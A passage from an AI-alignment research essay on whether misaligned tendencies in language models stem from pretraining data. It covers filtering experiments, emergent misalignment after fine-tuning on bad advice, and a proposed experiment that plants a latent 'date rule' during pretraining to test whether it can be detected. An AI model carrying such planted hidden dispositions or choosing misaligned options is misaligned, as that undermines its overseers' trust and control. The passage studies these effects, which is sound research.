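Filtering out a tendency is much harder than filtering out knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge because such knowledge comes from a small part of the training text, while a tendency such as toxicity does not depend on particular facts. Removing every reckless or cruel speaker would remove a large share of fiction and news, so the resulting model would differ from the ordinary one in far more than the behavior under study.

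*Alignment Pretraining* illustrates this limit. Its filtered model had seen very little text about AI, yet it chose the misaligned option in 31% of two-choice questions, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. The researchers later fine-tuned four models with different pretraining data on bad advice. All four became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining mixture consistently protected against it. Emergent misalignment therefore doesn't require extensive pretraining text about AI. However, the filter left in text containing human villains and bad advice, so the models could still have learned a harmful persona from that text.

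The same models did not drift back toward their pretrained levels of misalignment during further training on 728 million tokens of code and multiple-choice questions. This counts against a general pull toward pretrained behavior, but unlike Ji and colleagues' negative examples, the new data did not directly oppose the models' safety training.

An artificial world allows closer control over a model's training data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varies how much of the pretraining data shows a misaligned version of the tasks, from 32.5% to 100%. This share had little effect on how broadly misalignment spread after fine-tuning on an easy task. After fine-tuning on a hard task, misalignment outside that task rose from about 20% to 37% of its level on the task as the share grew. Task difficulty can therefore change how much pretraining matters, which is another reason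 to match difficulty. But all the models were pretrained on some data showing the misaligned version, so the experiment lacks a condition without it.

Cost is the main obstacle to repeating such work in larger models. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 GPU hours and $35,000 to train, and the researchers could not afford repeat seeds. Three seeds for each of two pretraining conditions would cost about $210,000, not counting the disposition experiments.

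Repeating pretraining with different seeds matters because random variation in pretraining can affect how a model generalizes after fine-tuning. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares 266 pretraining seeds and finds that fine-tuned models generalize differently even when they start from the same pretraining loss. It also tests new combinations of the starting weights and data orders from ten seeds. A seed's original result was almost no help in predicting the results of other combinations that used its starting weights or its data order. Giving a filtered and an unfiltered model the same starting weights would therefore not remove the random variation, since filtering changes the data. *Alignment Pretraining* cites evidence that language-model training is fairly stable across seeds, so the effect may be smaller in its models.

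Smaller models make a stricter comparison practical. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses models of 100 to 300 million parameters that were never exposed to a particular capability. It trains other models to imitate their outputs, starting from either random weights or a pretrained model. According to Zhou, models that once had the capability still recovered it faster after this training. Their outputs resembled those of a model without the capability, so the advantage probably came from something that remained in their weights.

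Researchers could also add a behavior to pretraining instead of removing one. They could train one model on the date rule near the end of pretraining, then give it ordinary assistant training until the rule no longer showed in its behavior. Another copy would get the same training without the rule and would first be trained on the rule during fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* found that text added in a final billion tokens, about 0.2% of the total, could shift behavior nearly as much as text added throughout.

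This experiment would test whether savings can detect a latent disposition. If the copy with the planted rule relearned it faster than the other copy, a lack of excess savings in a suspected case would be evidence against the disposition view, though the planted rule might still be shallower than a tendency learned from text throughout pretraining. If the copy relearned the rule no faster, a lack of excess savings would not be evidence about origin. Ji and colleagues found stronger rebound in larger and longer-trained models, so researchers should repeat the comparison at several sizes before applying a result from small models to much larger ones.
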